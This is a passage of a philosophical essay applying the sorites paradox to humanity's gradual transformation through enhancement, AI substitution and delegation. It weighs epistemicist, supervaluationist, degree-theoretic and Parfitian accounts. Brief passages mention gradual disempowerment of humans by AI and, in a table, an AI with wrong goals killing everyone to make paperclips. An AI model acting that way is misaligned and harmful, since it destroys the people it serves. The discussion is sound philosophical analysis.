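# Gradual Transformation and the Sorites Problem for Human Survival

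## A human future changed in small steps, and the argument of the heap

Gradual transformation is the possibility that humanity comes to an end through many small changes, with no disaster or sudden extinction. People might alter their bodies and minds a little at a time, let machines take over jobs and friendships, and leave more and more decisions to software, until the beings who run the world have nothing recognizably human about them. Would humanity have survived? If not, when did it stop existing? These questions have the same form as the sorites paradox, or argument of the heap, an ancient Greek puzzle in which a heap of grain loses one grain at a time and no single loss seems to stop it from being a heap.

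Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and historian of the idea of human extinction, raises this worry in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Torres criticizes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that humans should "merge" with their machines and in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". Torres agrees that the process has started, citing students who have chatbots write their essays, lonely people who befriend chatbots, and AI songs on the streaming charts. Torres writes that each small step "may appear relatively trivial", but that the process ends with humans losing their power, then their usefulness, then their existence.

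The article's evidence all comes from the earliest steps. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to produce an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands, though a handful of well-known cheats would be enough to produce that result. Torres argues that habituation leads people from chatbot-written term papers to the replacement of the species: they protest at a novelty, get used to it, and judge the next one from that new starting point. This causal claim could be false, since people might get used to chatbots and still balk at brain surgery. The argument of the heap requires only an ordered series of steps, whether or not each causes the next, and it would be just as puzzling if the steps were a thousand years apart.

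### The argument and its parts

Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the puzzle, and "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. The Sceptics later used it as a weapon against the Stoics, who claimed to have knowledge. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Starting premise: one million grains of wheat make a heap.
2. Tolerance premise: if some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer makes a heap too.
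3. Conclusion: one grain makes a heap.

If a million grains make a heap, applying the tolerance premise once shows that 999,999 grains do too, and applying it again shows that 999,998 do. After 999,999 applications, the conclusion is that a single grain is a heap. This is absurd, even though each step is a simple inference (if A, then B; A; so B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument also works in the other direction. One grain does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. Together, the two arguments imply that any number of grains makes a heap and that no number does.

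The problem arises because "heap" is a vague term: no clear line divides the things it applies to from the things it does not. "Tall", "old", "bald" and "blue" are also vague, unlike "prime number". Vague terms have borderline cases, where the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Vagueness differs from ambiguity. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean a riverside or a financial institution, but one meaning does not gradually become the other. "Humanity" is both vague and ambiguous, and it helps to keep the two problems separate.

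The tolerance premise takes its name from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who described vague terms as tolerant of very small differences. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff 1997) gives the example of a man who weighs 100 pounds and is thin. If a thin man always stays thin after gaining an ounce, then this man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds, because no single one of those 6,400 ounces can change whether he is thin. Philosophers commonly agree that we should reject the tolerance premise, but Graff points out that rejecting it does not yet solve the puzzle. If a million grains make a heap and one grain does not, then somewhere in the count down from a million there must be a first number that fails to make a heap, even though one more grain would make one. Anyone who rejects the tolerance premise therefore seems committed to a cutoff that nobody can identify and few people believe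 in. The rival theories of vagueness differ largely over whether such a cutoff exists and why nobody can find it.

An informal version of the puzzle, the "forced march", bears closely on the human case. A competent speaker goes through the series and must classify each item in turn. If she says that a million grains make a heap, she must say the same of 999,999, since she can hardly change her verdict over one grain, and so on. Either she ends by calling a single grain a heap or she stops somewhere without a good reason for stopping there. People who had to approve or refuse changes to humanity one at a time would be in a similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dorothy Edgington, a philosopher of language, on a milder everyday case, the dieter who does not care about the difference that one chocolate will make.

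### Enhancement, substitution and delegation

Small changes could lead away from present humanity by three routes. One is enhancement, which alters people's bodies or minds so that their capacities exceed what they were. Doctors already put electrodes in the brain to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants restore hearing, but these devices bring a patient back towards ordinary functioning. An implant that linked a healthy person's brain directly to the internet would go beyond that. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, mentions such links among the technologies that a future posthuman species might build into its bodies, and Elon Musk's company Neuralink is working on them.

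Substitution puts machines in roles that people used to hold, without changing anyone's body or mind. For example, a company might stop hiring junior staff and subscribe to an AI system that does their work.

Delegation changes who decides without removing anyone. A teacher who hands grading to an AI system still stands at the front of the classroom, but the software decides the marks. Torres's 2026 article cites studies in which six in ten teachers delegate grading tasks to AI, and concludes that when the students' essays also come from a chatbot, there is no human in the loop at all. The figure does not fully support that conclusion, since a teacher who delegates grading can still review the result.

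Real cases can shift from one route to another. An acquaintance of Torres uses AI as a coworker and gives it the tedious tasks, which is delegation. If the employer decides that the AI can do the job alone, delegation becomes substitution. Torres regards a student who can no longer think through a problem without a chatbot as having a mind partly fused with the machine, which comes close to a change in what the student is. Delegation and substitution can also become very extensive without any enhancement. Some researchers call this prospect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover.

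### A series of one hundred steps

To put the argument of the heap to work on humanity, one needs a series to run it on. Take 100 small steps that lead from present humanity, at stage 0, to stage 100, where nothing recognizably human remains. Call this the transformation series. Three scores describe each stage:

- the human body score, for how far the bodies of the beings around still resemble present human bodies;
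- the human capacities score, for how much of present human thought, feeling and skill those beings still have and use;
- the decision score, for the share of important decisions that people make.

All three scores start at 100 and fall by one point at each step, so each is 100 − *n* at stage *n* and reaches zero at stage 100. The capacities score does not measure power. A being that calculated a million times faster than any person but had lost friendship, humour and grief would score low on it.

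The series is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the starting value of 100 is a convention, since software already makes some important decisions. Even if the steps began, they might not continue.

It does meet the three conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for a sorites argument. There is a finite series in an order that bears on whether the term applies; neighbours in the series differ only slightly; and the term is true of the first item and false of the last. So the argument goes through as it did with wheat:

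1. Humanity exists at stage 0.
2. If humanity exists at any stage, it exists at the next, because one point on each score is too little to end it.
3. Humanity exists at stage 100.

The argument also works in reverse. Humanity does not exist at stage 100, and a single point cannot bring it into being, so humanity does not exist now. This reversal is a useful check on the argument that people have merged with technology ever since *Homo habilis* made stone tools, so the next merger will leave them as human as the last. The same reasoning, started from the far end, implies that people with pacemakers have already stopped being human. Torres grants the point about stone tools but answers that some technologies improve humanity while keeping it human, and others turn it into something else. There are surely clear cases of both, but the article gives no way to tell where the line falls between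 the pacemaker and the mind that runs on a computer.

The series assumes that humanity is clearly absent at stage 100, but that depends on how "humanity" is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", a definition that *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) examines at some length. If intelligent machines run the world at stage 100, then humanity still exists on Bostrom's definition, and the conclusion of the forward argument is true. For someone who accepts that definition, the series would need a different end state to pose a puzzle.

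The three scores also need not fall at the same pace. If the decision score drops five points at each step while the other two drop one, it reaches zero at stage 20, when the body and capacity scores are still at 80. People at that stage would be much like those alive today but in charge of nothing. If the body score reaches zero first, the result could be a self-governing population of minds in machines, with human memories and tastes. A heap of wheat has only one measure, the number of grains, but this case has three, and people who disagree about which of them matters will place the borderline cases at different stages or deny that a given stage is borderline at all.

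Treating the steps as equal is also a simplification. The tolerance premise is persuasive only when the change is small. Uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, would remove the whole body in one step, and Torres expects uploaded minds to share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals break down. Humanity would lose many points at once, and a person could object to that without having to resolve the sorites problem.

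### Why there is no last death

Human extinction is usually defined as the destruction of all members of the species *Homo sapiens*, as in *Human extinction*, an entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement. A definition of this kind works well for the dodo. Every bird was clearly a dodo or clearly something else, so one of them was the last, and the species ended when it died.

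No such death occurs in the transformation series. If people go on living ordinary lifespans and having children, and each generation differs from its parents by a point or two, then everybody who dies at stage 60 leaves behind others just like them, and so does everybody who dies at stage 61. Torres's 2025 paper defines extinction more abstractly, as having occurred if there were instances of humanity at one time and none at some later time. The series as a whole can meet this definition, with stage 0 as the earlier time and stage 100 as the later. In that case humanity went extinct somewhere in between, but the definition doesn't determine where.

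Extinction is harder to date than the dodo example suggests, even when no species is changing into another. Van Dooren (2026), a philosopher who studies species loss, calls it misleading to define extinction as the death of the last individual. He describes a "dull edge" of extinction, a slow unravelling that starts well before that death and continues long afterwards. He gives the example of India's vultures, whose decline harmed other species as well as human health, livelihoods and religious practice. His dull edge differs somewhat from the one at issue here, because it is clear throughout the decline which birds are vultures.

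How much the date of extinction matters depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes the process, Going Extinct, from the condition that follows it, Being Extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, all the badness lies in the process, in the suffering and the lives cut short. Someone who holds such a view can judge that a voluntary, painless transformation series contains nothing bad, without deciding when humanity went extinct. Further-loss views also count the losses that come with humanity's absence, such as all the good lives that would have followed, so the badness increases sharply once the last person has gone. The transformation series has no obvious stage at which to place that increase. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, so the 2026 article's objection to the merge has to rest on what happens to people along the way. The article predicts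 that those whom the elites leave behind will be enslaved and then eliminated. An equivalence theorist would have much less to object to in a series where everyone goes willingly from stage 0 to stage 100.

### Which individuals, and how many

This case involves two layers of vagueness. It is unclear whether a particular being at stage 50 is human, and it is also unclear how many humans there must be for humanity to exist.

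The upper layer would remain even if every individual were a clear case. Biologists speak of a minimum viable population, the size below which a species has too little genetic diversity to persist. Torres's 2025 paper notes that for humans it may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. Even an exact figure would not settle when humanity stops existing, since a species of 100 members may be doomed and still exist. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, which Torres discusses, a plague leaves a single survivor, Lionel Verney. By the usual definition, humanity exists for as long as he does. Yet Verney himself lists the arts and sciences that have vanished and mourns "man", in the collective sense, as already lost ("It is all over now").

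The two layers interact if, at stage 60, a few remote valleys hold 5,000 unaltered people while the rest of the world holds eight billion altered beings, all of them borderline cases. On the usual definition, humanity plainly exists because of the unaltered people. But whether 5,000 people are enough for a lasting population is disputed, and it would be odd if humanity's fate depended on their birth rate when eight billion near-humans were also alive. If there were no unaltered people, a headcount would not settle whether humanity exists, because nobody can count the members of a group without first knowing who belongs to it.

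### Three endings under one name

The other problem is ambiguity, which is easier to make progress on than vagueness. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Two people who both want to prevent human extinction may therefore want different things. Torres's 2023 article is a polemic against what Torres sees as the ideology of leading figures in AI, but its classification of human extinction is useful whatever one thinks of the polemic. Torres counts at least six types and defines three of them in the article.

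Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors. A successor is anything that comes after humanity and takes its place. Normative extinction occurs if humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres's examples can be classified as follows, with a plain catastrophe added for comparison.

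| Case | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills everyone and nothing takes humanity's place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gene-edited posthumans arise, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out | Yes | No | Only if the posthumans lack something essential |
| Intelligent machines take over as humans dwindle to none | Yes | No | Only if the machines lack something essential |
| Machines without any conscious experience replace humanity | Yes | No | Yes, if consciousness is essential |
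| An AI with the wrong goals kills everyone and makes paperclips for ever | Yes | No | Yes |

An older use of "terminal extinction" can mislead. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres used the term for the case in which humanity disappears and leaves no successors, which is now called final extinction. In the same comment, Torres used "phyletic extinction" for the case in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species, which is where the enhancement route would end.

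The transformation series does not end in final extinction, provided that someone or something is making the decisions at stage 100, because whatever makes them is a successor. Terminal extinction has happened by stage 100, but it has no precise date because the species has no precise boundary. Ring species are natural series of this sort, chains of populations in which each can breed with its neighbours but the two ends cannot breed with each other. Whether normative extinction has happened depends on what one takes to be essential. If it is a moral standing comparable to that of present humans, "comparable" is also vague. If it is consciousness, the series may not provide the answer, since none of the three scores measures whether the beings at stage 100 feel anything.

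## Whether one of the steps is the last human one

Humanity exists at stage 0 of the transformation series and is gone by stage 100, so we can ask which step ended it. Suppose competent speakers agree that humanity clearly exists at every stage up to stage 20, where all three scores are still at 80, and clearly does not exist from stage 80 onwards, where they are 20 or less. The stages in between are borderline cases. A step is the crossing if humanity exists before it and not after it. If there is a crossing, it is one of the 60 steps from the 21st to the 80th, and the step before it was the last human one.

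Philosophers of vagueness disagree about what it would mean for one of these steps to be the last human one. Derek Parfit, who reached similar puzzles through his work on personal identity, thought that people could sometimes know everything that had happened, still have no answer to whether a person had survived, and have no reason to be troubled by that.

### A crossing that nobody can find

The simplest answer is that one of the 60 steps crosses from human to non-human, and nobody can find out which. This view is epistemicism, which treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) contrasts it with the more common picture, in which a vague word has a blurred boundary, like the edge of a shadow. Epistemicists hold that a word like "red" has a sharp boundary, but people don't know where it is. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held an early version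 of the view, and Timothy Williamson is its best-known modern defender.

Its main attraction is that it requires no change to ordinary logic. Logicians traditionally assume that every statement is either true or false, a principle called bivalence. Since "humanity exists" is true at stage 20 and false at stage 80, it follows, as it did for the heap, that one of the steps in between takes the statement from true to false. Avoiding this result requires changing the logic. Williamson (2016) observes, in an essay for general readers, that people reason mostly in vague terms. A logic that failed for vague words would therefore fail for most of what people say.

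The epistemicist still has to explain why no one can find the crossing, and Williamson does so with a margin-for-error argument. To know something, a person must not have been able to be wrong about it easily. If a woman glances at a jar of sweets and correctly guesses that there are 412, she does not know this, because she would have said the same if there had been 411. Williamson applies this requirement to words. The exact cutoff for "humanity" depends on how a great many people use the word, and if they had used it slightly differently, the cutoff would have been in a slightly different place.

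Suppose the 48th step is the crossing, so that stage 47 is the last human stage. An observer at stage 47 says that humanity still exists, and she is right. But if people had used the word "humanity" a little more strictly, the crossing would have been the 47th step. She could not have detected the difference, so she would have said the same thing, and it would have been false. She is right by luck and therefore does not know that humanity still exists. At stage 20 she does know, since no small change in usage would move the cutoff back before that stage. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, stresses that the errors she narrowly avoids involve a difference in what the words mean, with the facts held fixed. More research on the beings at stage 47 would therefore not help her.

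Someone who accepts all this can still have a degree of confidence about each step. If she has no reason to favour any of the 60 doubtful steps, she should give each a 1 in 60 chance (about 1.7%) of being the crossing. After *n* steps, for *n* between 20 and 80, her confidence that humanity has ended is (*n* − 20)/60. It reaches 10% after step 26, 25% after step 35 and 50% after step 50. Equal chances are only an assumption, and she might think the middle steps more likely than those at the edges.

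But she cannot give every step a chance of zero if she is certain that one of them is the crossing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes the point with bets. If she bet against each of the 60 steps being the crossing, she would have to lose one bet, and her bookmaker could demand payment without knowing which one. This may explain why the tolerance premise is so tempting. Each step is very unlikely to be the crossing, so people round its chance down to zero, even though the 60 chances add up to one.

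Some philosophers doubt that ordinary probability applies here. Stephen Schiffer imagines Donald, who is borderline old and borderline bald. Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that Donald is both old and bald as that he is old, whereas combining two uncertain claims normally lowers confidence. Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. If Field is right, a citizen at stage 50 could regret how far things had gone, but she could not sensibly worry that a recent step was the one that ended humanity. The 1.7% figure is therefore only as credible as the claim that there is a hidden fact about which step ended humanity.

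The main objection to epistemicism is that this hidden fact is very hard to believe. Nobody who uses the word "humanity" has ever intended to draw a line between stage 47 and stage 48, so it is unclear how their usage could have drawn one. Williamson replies that usage fixes meaning in a way too complicated for anyone to trace, and he compares the threshold to long-range weather, which a butterfly's wings might change. He adds that when usage favours "human" no more than "not human", the claim that something is human is false, because a statement is false if nothing makes it true. If this is correct, the evenly balanced stages all fall on the non-human side, and our observer has some reason to shift her belief towards the earlier steps. Philosophers still dispute whether this rule works.

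*Vagueness*, a chapter for the Routledge companion to the philosophy of language, raises a different difficulty. People readily accept that one ticket will win a lottery, even though they can't know in advance which one. If the crossing were like the winning ticket in a lottery of 60, they should accept it just as easily, but they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an epistemicist explanation from Graff, who argues that the cutoff moves with the speaker's interests. When someone compares two neighbouring stages, the stages are so obviously similar that telling them apart isn't worth the effort, so the cutoff lies elsewhere for the moment. Because the cutoff is never between the stages being compared, people conclude that it doesn't exist.

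Williamson's argument about knowledge has critics too. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, present cases in which a belief fails his safety test and still counts as knowledge. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that his margin-for-error principles do not hold for every kind of inexact knowledge. If these criticisms succeed, the epistemicist can still hold that one step crosses a sharp line, but has no good explanation of why nobody can find it.

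### Sixty ways to sharpen one word

Supervaluationists think there is no line because nobody has drawn one. People have settled that "humanity" applies at stage 10 and not at stage 90, but they have left the middle undecided, much as nobody has decided exactly which rocks at the foot of Mount Everest belong to it. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) proposed a logic for such words. It considers all the ways people could make a word precise without misusing it. I will call these sharpenings.

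A sharpening must be consistent with the clear cases and with obvious connections between the stages, so it cannot count stage 60 as human while excluding stage 40. In the transformation series that leaves 60 sharpenings, one for each possible crossing from the 21st step to the 80th. A statement is true if it is true on all 60, false if it is false on all 60, and otherwise neither. "Humanity exists at stage 10" is true on every sharpening. "Humanity exists at stage 50" is true on 30 and false on 30, so it is neither true nor false. "The 48th step is the crossing" is also neither, because it is true on one sharpening and false on 59, and the same goes for every other doubtful step. But "Some step is the crossing" is true, because every sharpening has a crossing, even though it is not true of any particular step that it is the crossing.

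Supervaluationism blocks the sorites argument. The tolerance premise is false because it fails at one step on every sharpening, but nobody can truly say of any particular step that it fails there. The view also explains why research would not settle whether humanity still exists at stage 50, since there is no truth about it to find. It may change what people should believe. An epistemicist at stage 50 could be 50% confident that humanity still exists, while a supervaluationist might have no confidence either that it does or that it doesn't. The reason would be a principle discussed in the Routledge chapter *Vagueness*, that one should believe a claim only to the extent that one believes it to be true.

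The obvious complaint is that this is a strange use of "some". If I say that one of the people in a room stole my wallet, I normally imply that there is a person in the room of whom that is true. Supervaluationists have to deny that "some step is the crossing" works this way. They accept that it is true that there is a crossing somewhere, but reject the claim that there is a step of which it is true that it is the crossing. Only the second claim, they say, would amount to a sharp boundary. Critics respond that supervaluationists assert the existence of a crossing and then take it back when asked about it. Rosanna Keefe (2000) accepts that the result is counterintuitive but argues that the theory as a whole does better than its rivals. I think this is a reasonable defence, but the result is still odd, and someone who turned to supervaluationism to avoid the sentence "some step is the crossing"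 still has to accept it.

Fine himself became dissatisfied with the view. In work from 2020, he holds that indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases and that no single case can be indeterminate by itself. On that approach, one could say that the series leaves unsettled how far humanity extends, but not that stage 50, taken alone, is a borderline case.

### Truth by degrees

A supervaluationist holds that "this is humanity" is neither true nor false at both stage 25 and stage 75, even though stage 25 is much closer to present humanity. Degree theorists try to account for this difference by letting truth come in degrees between 0 and 1, so that "this is humanity" becomes gradually less true as the series goes on.

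A standard version uses the logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Let "this is humanity" be true to degree 1 − *n*/100 at stage *n*, so that it is wholly true at stage 0, half true at stage 50 and wholly false at stage 100. The tolerance premise supplies 100 conditionals of the form "if this stage is humanity, so is the next". Łukasiewicz counts a conditional as wholly true when its second part is at least as true as its first. Otherwise the conditional falls short of full truth by the difference between them:

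degree of "if A, then B" = 1 − (degree of A − degree of B).

For the 51st step, A is true to degree 0.50 and B to degree 0.49, so the conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.99 for every step. People accept each conditional because it is almost perfectly true. But each use of one can lower the degree of truth by 0.01, and after 100 uses it has fallen from 1 to 0. Logicians differ on how to describe the fault. If a valid argument only has to preserve perfect truth, the sorites argument is valid but its conditional premises are not perfectly true. Kenton Machina (1976) required the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. By that standard the argument is invalid, because its least true premise has degree 0.99 and its conclusion has degree 0.

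The calculation spreads the decline over all 100 steps. That makes "this is humanity" true only to degree 0.8 at stage 20, which was supposed to be a clear case. If clear cases are wholly true, the decline has to fit into the 60 doubtful steps, and each conditional there is true to degree 1 − 1/60, or about 0.983. An epistemicist who spreads her belief evenly over those steps gives the same conditional a 98.3% chance of being true. Her number measures uncertainty about a statement that is either wholly true or wholly false, while the degree theorist's measures how true the statement is.

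The difference appears when claims are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the simplest rules: "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two, "A or B" is as true as the truer of the two, and the degree of truth of "not A" is 1 minus that of A. The last column shows the results of applying these rules to the version that falls by 0.01 at each step.

| Claim | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Degree theory |
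|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity exists at stage 50 | True or false, but nobody can know which | Neither true nor false | 0.5 |
| Humanity either exists at stage 50 or does not | True | True | 0.5 |
| Some step is the crossing | True | True | 0.5 |
| Humanity exists at stage 60 but not at stage 40 | False | False | 0.4 |

The last row shows the most serious problem for the degree theory. Every score is lower at stage 60 than at stage 40, so it makes no sense to say that humanity exists at the later stage and not at the earlier one. The degree theorist has to call this claim 0.4 true, because each half is true to that degree. Fine calls such links between borderline claims penumbral connections, and he rejected the degree approach partly because it cannot account for them.

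Degree theorists can reply by changing the rule for "and". Łukasiewicz's logic allows a stricter rule, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. This makes the claim about stages 60 and 40 wholly false, since 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 is below 0. But under this rule, repeating a claim can make it less true. "Humanity exists at stage 50" is half true, but "humanity exists at stage 50, and humanity exists at stage 50" is wholly false. Dorothy Edgington's degree theory instead keeps classical logic and does not calculate the value of a combined claim from the values of its parts alone.

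It is also hard to say where the numbers come from. Nothing about stage 47 obviously makes "this is humanity" true to degree 0.53 rather than 0.54. Mark Sainsbury complains that the degree theorist has replaced one artificial line with infinitely many, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The problem gets worse if the three scores fall at different rates. I doubt that either of the two populations mentioned earlier, the ordinary people in charge of nothing and the self-governing minds in machines, is simply more human than the other, or that they are exactly equal. But if both get a number between 0 and 1, either one is more human or they are equally human.

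### Where the doubtful stages begin

Real speakers would not agree that the borderline cases start after stage 20, which was assumed for convenience. If stage 20 is clearly human, one more small step can hardly make stage 21 unclear. "Clearly human" is as vague as "human" and generates its own sorites argument. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Dusk is a familiar example, since it is hard to say when day becomes night and also hard to say when twilight begins.

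This is a problem for anyone who solves the original puzzle by putting a borderline region between the clear cases and the clear non-cases. A supervaluationist who allows a sharpening that puts the crossing at the 21st step, but not one that puts it at the 20th, has drawn a sharp line around the permissible sharpenings. Keefe answers that "permissible" is also vague. A degree theorist needs a last stage at which "this is humanity" is perfectly true, and that stage looks very much like the cutoff the theory was supposed to avoid. According to the Routledge chapter *Vagueness*, the problem is more pressing for degree theorists than for supervaluationists, who can at least describe their sharpenings in vague language.

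Epistemicists can handle it most easily, because they already accept hidden lines and can add one between the stages where people can know that humanity exists and the stages where they can't. But the 1.7% figure is then no longer precise. An even spread of probability gives each step 2% if the doubtful region has 50 steps, and about 1.4% if it has 70.

Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order vagueness exists. Wright now rejects it, and sceptics point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that people avoid repeating "borderline" for the same reason that they avoid saying "I know that I know that I know", which is confusing but meaningful. Bobzien (2013) argues in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* that those who find the idea paradoxical have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case. The dispute has some practical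 importance for the human series, because a society that wanted to avoid the crossing by stopping before the first doubtful stage would have to identify that stage. If "doubtful" is vague too, that is no easier than identifying the crossing.

### Parfit's hundred switches

Suppose the people at stage 50 know everything about their bodies, their minds and who makes their decisions. Parfit's work on personal identity suggests a way to argue that there is nothing further for them to find out when they ask whether humanity has survived.

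Parfit was a reductionist about personal identity. He held that being the same person from one day to the next just consists in other facts, such as a sufficient degree of physical and psychological connection. His Combined Spectrum example tests this view. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* (2022) retells it with switches. Derek walks into an operating room at 9:12, and somebody walks out at 9:13. In that minute a scientist can flip up to 100 switches, and each additional switch slightly weakens the physical and psychological relations between Derek and the person who comes out.

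The person who leaves is still Derek if she flips one switch, but if she flips all 100, Derek is gone and someone else leaves, whom Pummer calls Greta. With 50 flipped, the person who leaves is related to Derek in some of the ways that people are normally related to their earlier selves, but to a much lower degree. If being Derek requires these relations to hold to a high enough degree, and nothing settles exactly what degree is enough, then for some numbers of switches the question "is this Derek?" has no yes-or-no answer.

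Most people find this absurd when they imagine lying on the operating table, because they want to know whether they will wake up. Parfit answers that if the scientist flips 50 switches, there is only one possible outcome, in which the relations hold to the degree that 50 switches leave. "Derek survived" and "Derek did not survive" both describe that outcome, rather than two different possibilities, one where Derek wakes up and one where someone else does. A reductionist could choose an exact number of switches as the limit, but Parfit warns that an arbitrary choice cannot show that anything important happens at that number.

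The comparison with nations makes this easier to accept. Most people are already reductionists about countries. They think a country's continued existence just consists in facts about its members, territory, culture and government. Historians could know every law, border and ruler of the eastern Roman Empire until the fall of Constantinople in 1453 and still disagree about whether the state that fell was Rome. They would be disagreeing about whether to use the word, not about a fact they had yet to discover.

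Parfit's argument is about persons, and extending it to humankind is an inference. It requires the premise that humanity's existence just consists in facts about the bodies, capacities and decisions that the three scores describe, together with facts about descent and culture. Given that premise, stage 50 resembles the operating room after 50 switches. All three scores are at 50, and "humanity has survived" and "humanity has not survived" both describe that same world. The premise is arguably easier to accept for humankind than for a person, because humankind has members and institutions, as a country does, and no single point of view from which to wonder whether it will wake up.

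The hundred operations are alternatives, so nobody lives through the case of 50 switches on the way to the case of 51. The stages of the transformation, however, follow one another in time. Each stage inherits almost everything from the one before, so a chain of close resemblance links stage 100 to stage 0, even though the two have nothing recognizably human in common. A reductionist about humankind must therefore say whether survival requires direct likeness to present humanity or only such a chain. If a chain is enough, humanity never ends in the series. If direct likeness is needed, humanity's survival becomes less and less clear as the series goes on, as Derek's does.

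An epistemicist could also accept Parfit's view that nothing deep happens at the crossing. On Williamson's account, where the crossing falls depends on how people happen to use a word, so slightly different usage would have put it at another step without changing anybody's life. People might be unable to know which step it was and have little reason to care. The crossing need be no more dramatic than the moment a man becomes bald, though epistemicism sometimes frightens people because it seems to imply a secret moment of extinction.

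The "two descriptions" claim has a weakness, though. If I write "judgment" and learn that "judgement" is also correct, I will still say without hesitation that the word is spelled "judgment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people react differently when they learn that something is a borderline case. Someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy, and then hears that it is only borderline seaworthy, withdraws the claim or hedges it. If "humanity has survived" were simply one of two permissible descriptions of stage 50, people who asserted it would have no reason to hedge when they learned of the other, but surely they would hedge. A reductionist can answer that they hedge to avoid misleading people who expect a clear case. I find that plausible for heaps, but it is less obviously a full explanation when a person is wondering whether to believe that her own kind has ended.

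### Heaps, nations and minds

Pummer is willing to accept Parfit's calm reply for many sorites arguments, including those about heaps, hairy heads and being rich. Other things being equal, whether a pile of sand is a heap can just consist in whether it has enough grains. If we know how many grains a pile has, being unable to say whether it is a heap leaves no great mystery. But Pummer argues that the reply does not suit every property, even when the arguments have exactly the same form. It suits only properties that just consist in having enough of something else.

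Consciousness is the most persuasive counterexample. If an anaesthetist puts a patient under very gradually, it may be impossible to say when the patient stops being conscious. Still, it seems that at each moment there either is something it is like to be her or there isn't, since even a faint, confused experience is an experience. "She is conscious" and "she is not conscious" therefore seem to describe two different situations rather than the same situation in different words. Pummer considers the calm reply similarly controversial for being a person and for being the same person over time. Parfit himself admitted that most people think of their own survival as "unlike the continued existence of a heap of sand".

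This claim is about what seems true, and it could be wrong. Someone might insist that consciousness fades until there is no fact about whether any is left. I find this hard to make sense of, but it could still be true. Pummer's objection therefore doesn't refute a thoroughgoing reductionist, but it does show that nobody can dismiss a question about survival just because it has the form of the sorites.

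A question can also be unsettled in two ways. It may be unsettled today whether a sea battle will take place tomorrow, but there will either be one or not, and sailors have good reason to care which. In other cases, only one thing can happen and people have not decided what to call it. Pummer regards this second sort of indeterminacy as far less puzzling. If the survival of humanity is indeterminate at stage 50, whether that is a reason to worry depends on which sort of indeterminacy is meant.

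I think the vagueness of survival is harmless for most meanings of "humanity". If humanity is a biological species, or a civilization with a certain culture and certain institutions, its existence plausibly just consists in there being enough of the right beings with enough of the right features, and "enough" is vague in the ordinary way. If the changes come between generations, the fear a patient might feel in the operating room doesn't apply either, since no individual goes to sleep and fails to wake up.

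The case is different if survival requires that somebody still be conscious. Suppose that consciousness disappears somewhere between stage 0 and stage 100, as machines without feelings replace beings who had them. If Pummer's intuition is right, then at every moment there is either at least one conscious being or none, and one of the steps brings the first moment with none. Outside observers might find that step no easier to locate than Williamson's crossing. But the boundary would not depend on how people use a word, and it would matter a great deal which side of it a given stage fell on.

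Whether one stage is better than another is also hard to treat as a choice between descriptions. Pummer argues that there is a real difference between "better" and "not better", even where it is hard to say which applies. On further-loss views, humanity's disappearance is a large additional harm. People who hold these views cannot plausibly attach all of that harm to a boundary that exists only because of how people use the word "human". They can spread it over the series, so that each step loses a little of what was valuable, or attach it to something with a real boundary, such as the end of conscious experience. If they spread it, they no longer need to know which step was the last human one, but they do need to say how much was lost at each step and why.

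## The view that humanity lasts only while human beings do

How much is lost at each step depends on what humanity is. The simplest account is that humanity consists of human beings and lasts exactly as long as they do. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a stricter version in *‘Humanity’*. She argues that the dictionary definition, all living human beings, counts humanity as surviving in cases where most people would think it had ended. Her own definition adds conditions, and humanity ends if any of them is no longer met.

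### Four ways for humanity to end

In Finneron-Burns's first case, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. By the dictionary definition, humanity has survived. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of well-being, could add that a few happy lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was. She doubts that anyone who works to prevent extinction would be satisfied with a few happy people left.

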